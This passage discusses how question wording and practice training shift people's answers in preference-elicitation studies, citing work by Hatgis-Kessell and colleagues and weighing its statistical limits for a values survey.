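Rewording the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards points. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to direct people towards expected outcomes produced a statistically significant shift only towards regret. The groups were very small, and the statistical tests compared individual judgements, many of which came from the same person, so the results are less certain than the significance levels suggest.

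A values survey could use the same approach to teach people what "most important" and the threshold mean, but the training might change what people say they value instead of how accurately they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check for this because they had taught people the true rewards, but nobody has such a reference for Ana's values. A designer could let people practise answering for an invented person whose priorities the survey describes, correct their mistakes, and then ask about their own values without feedback.
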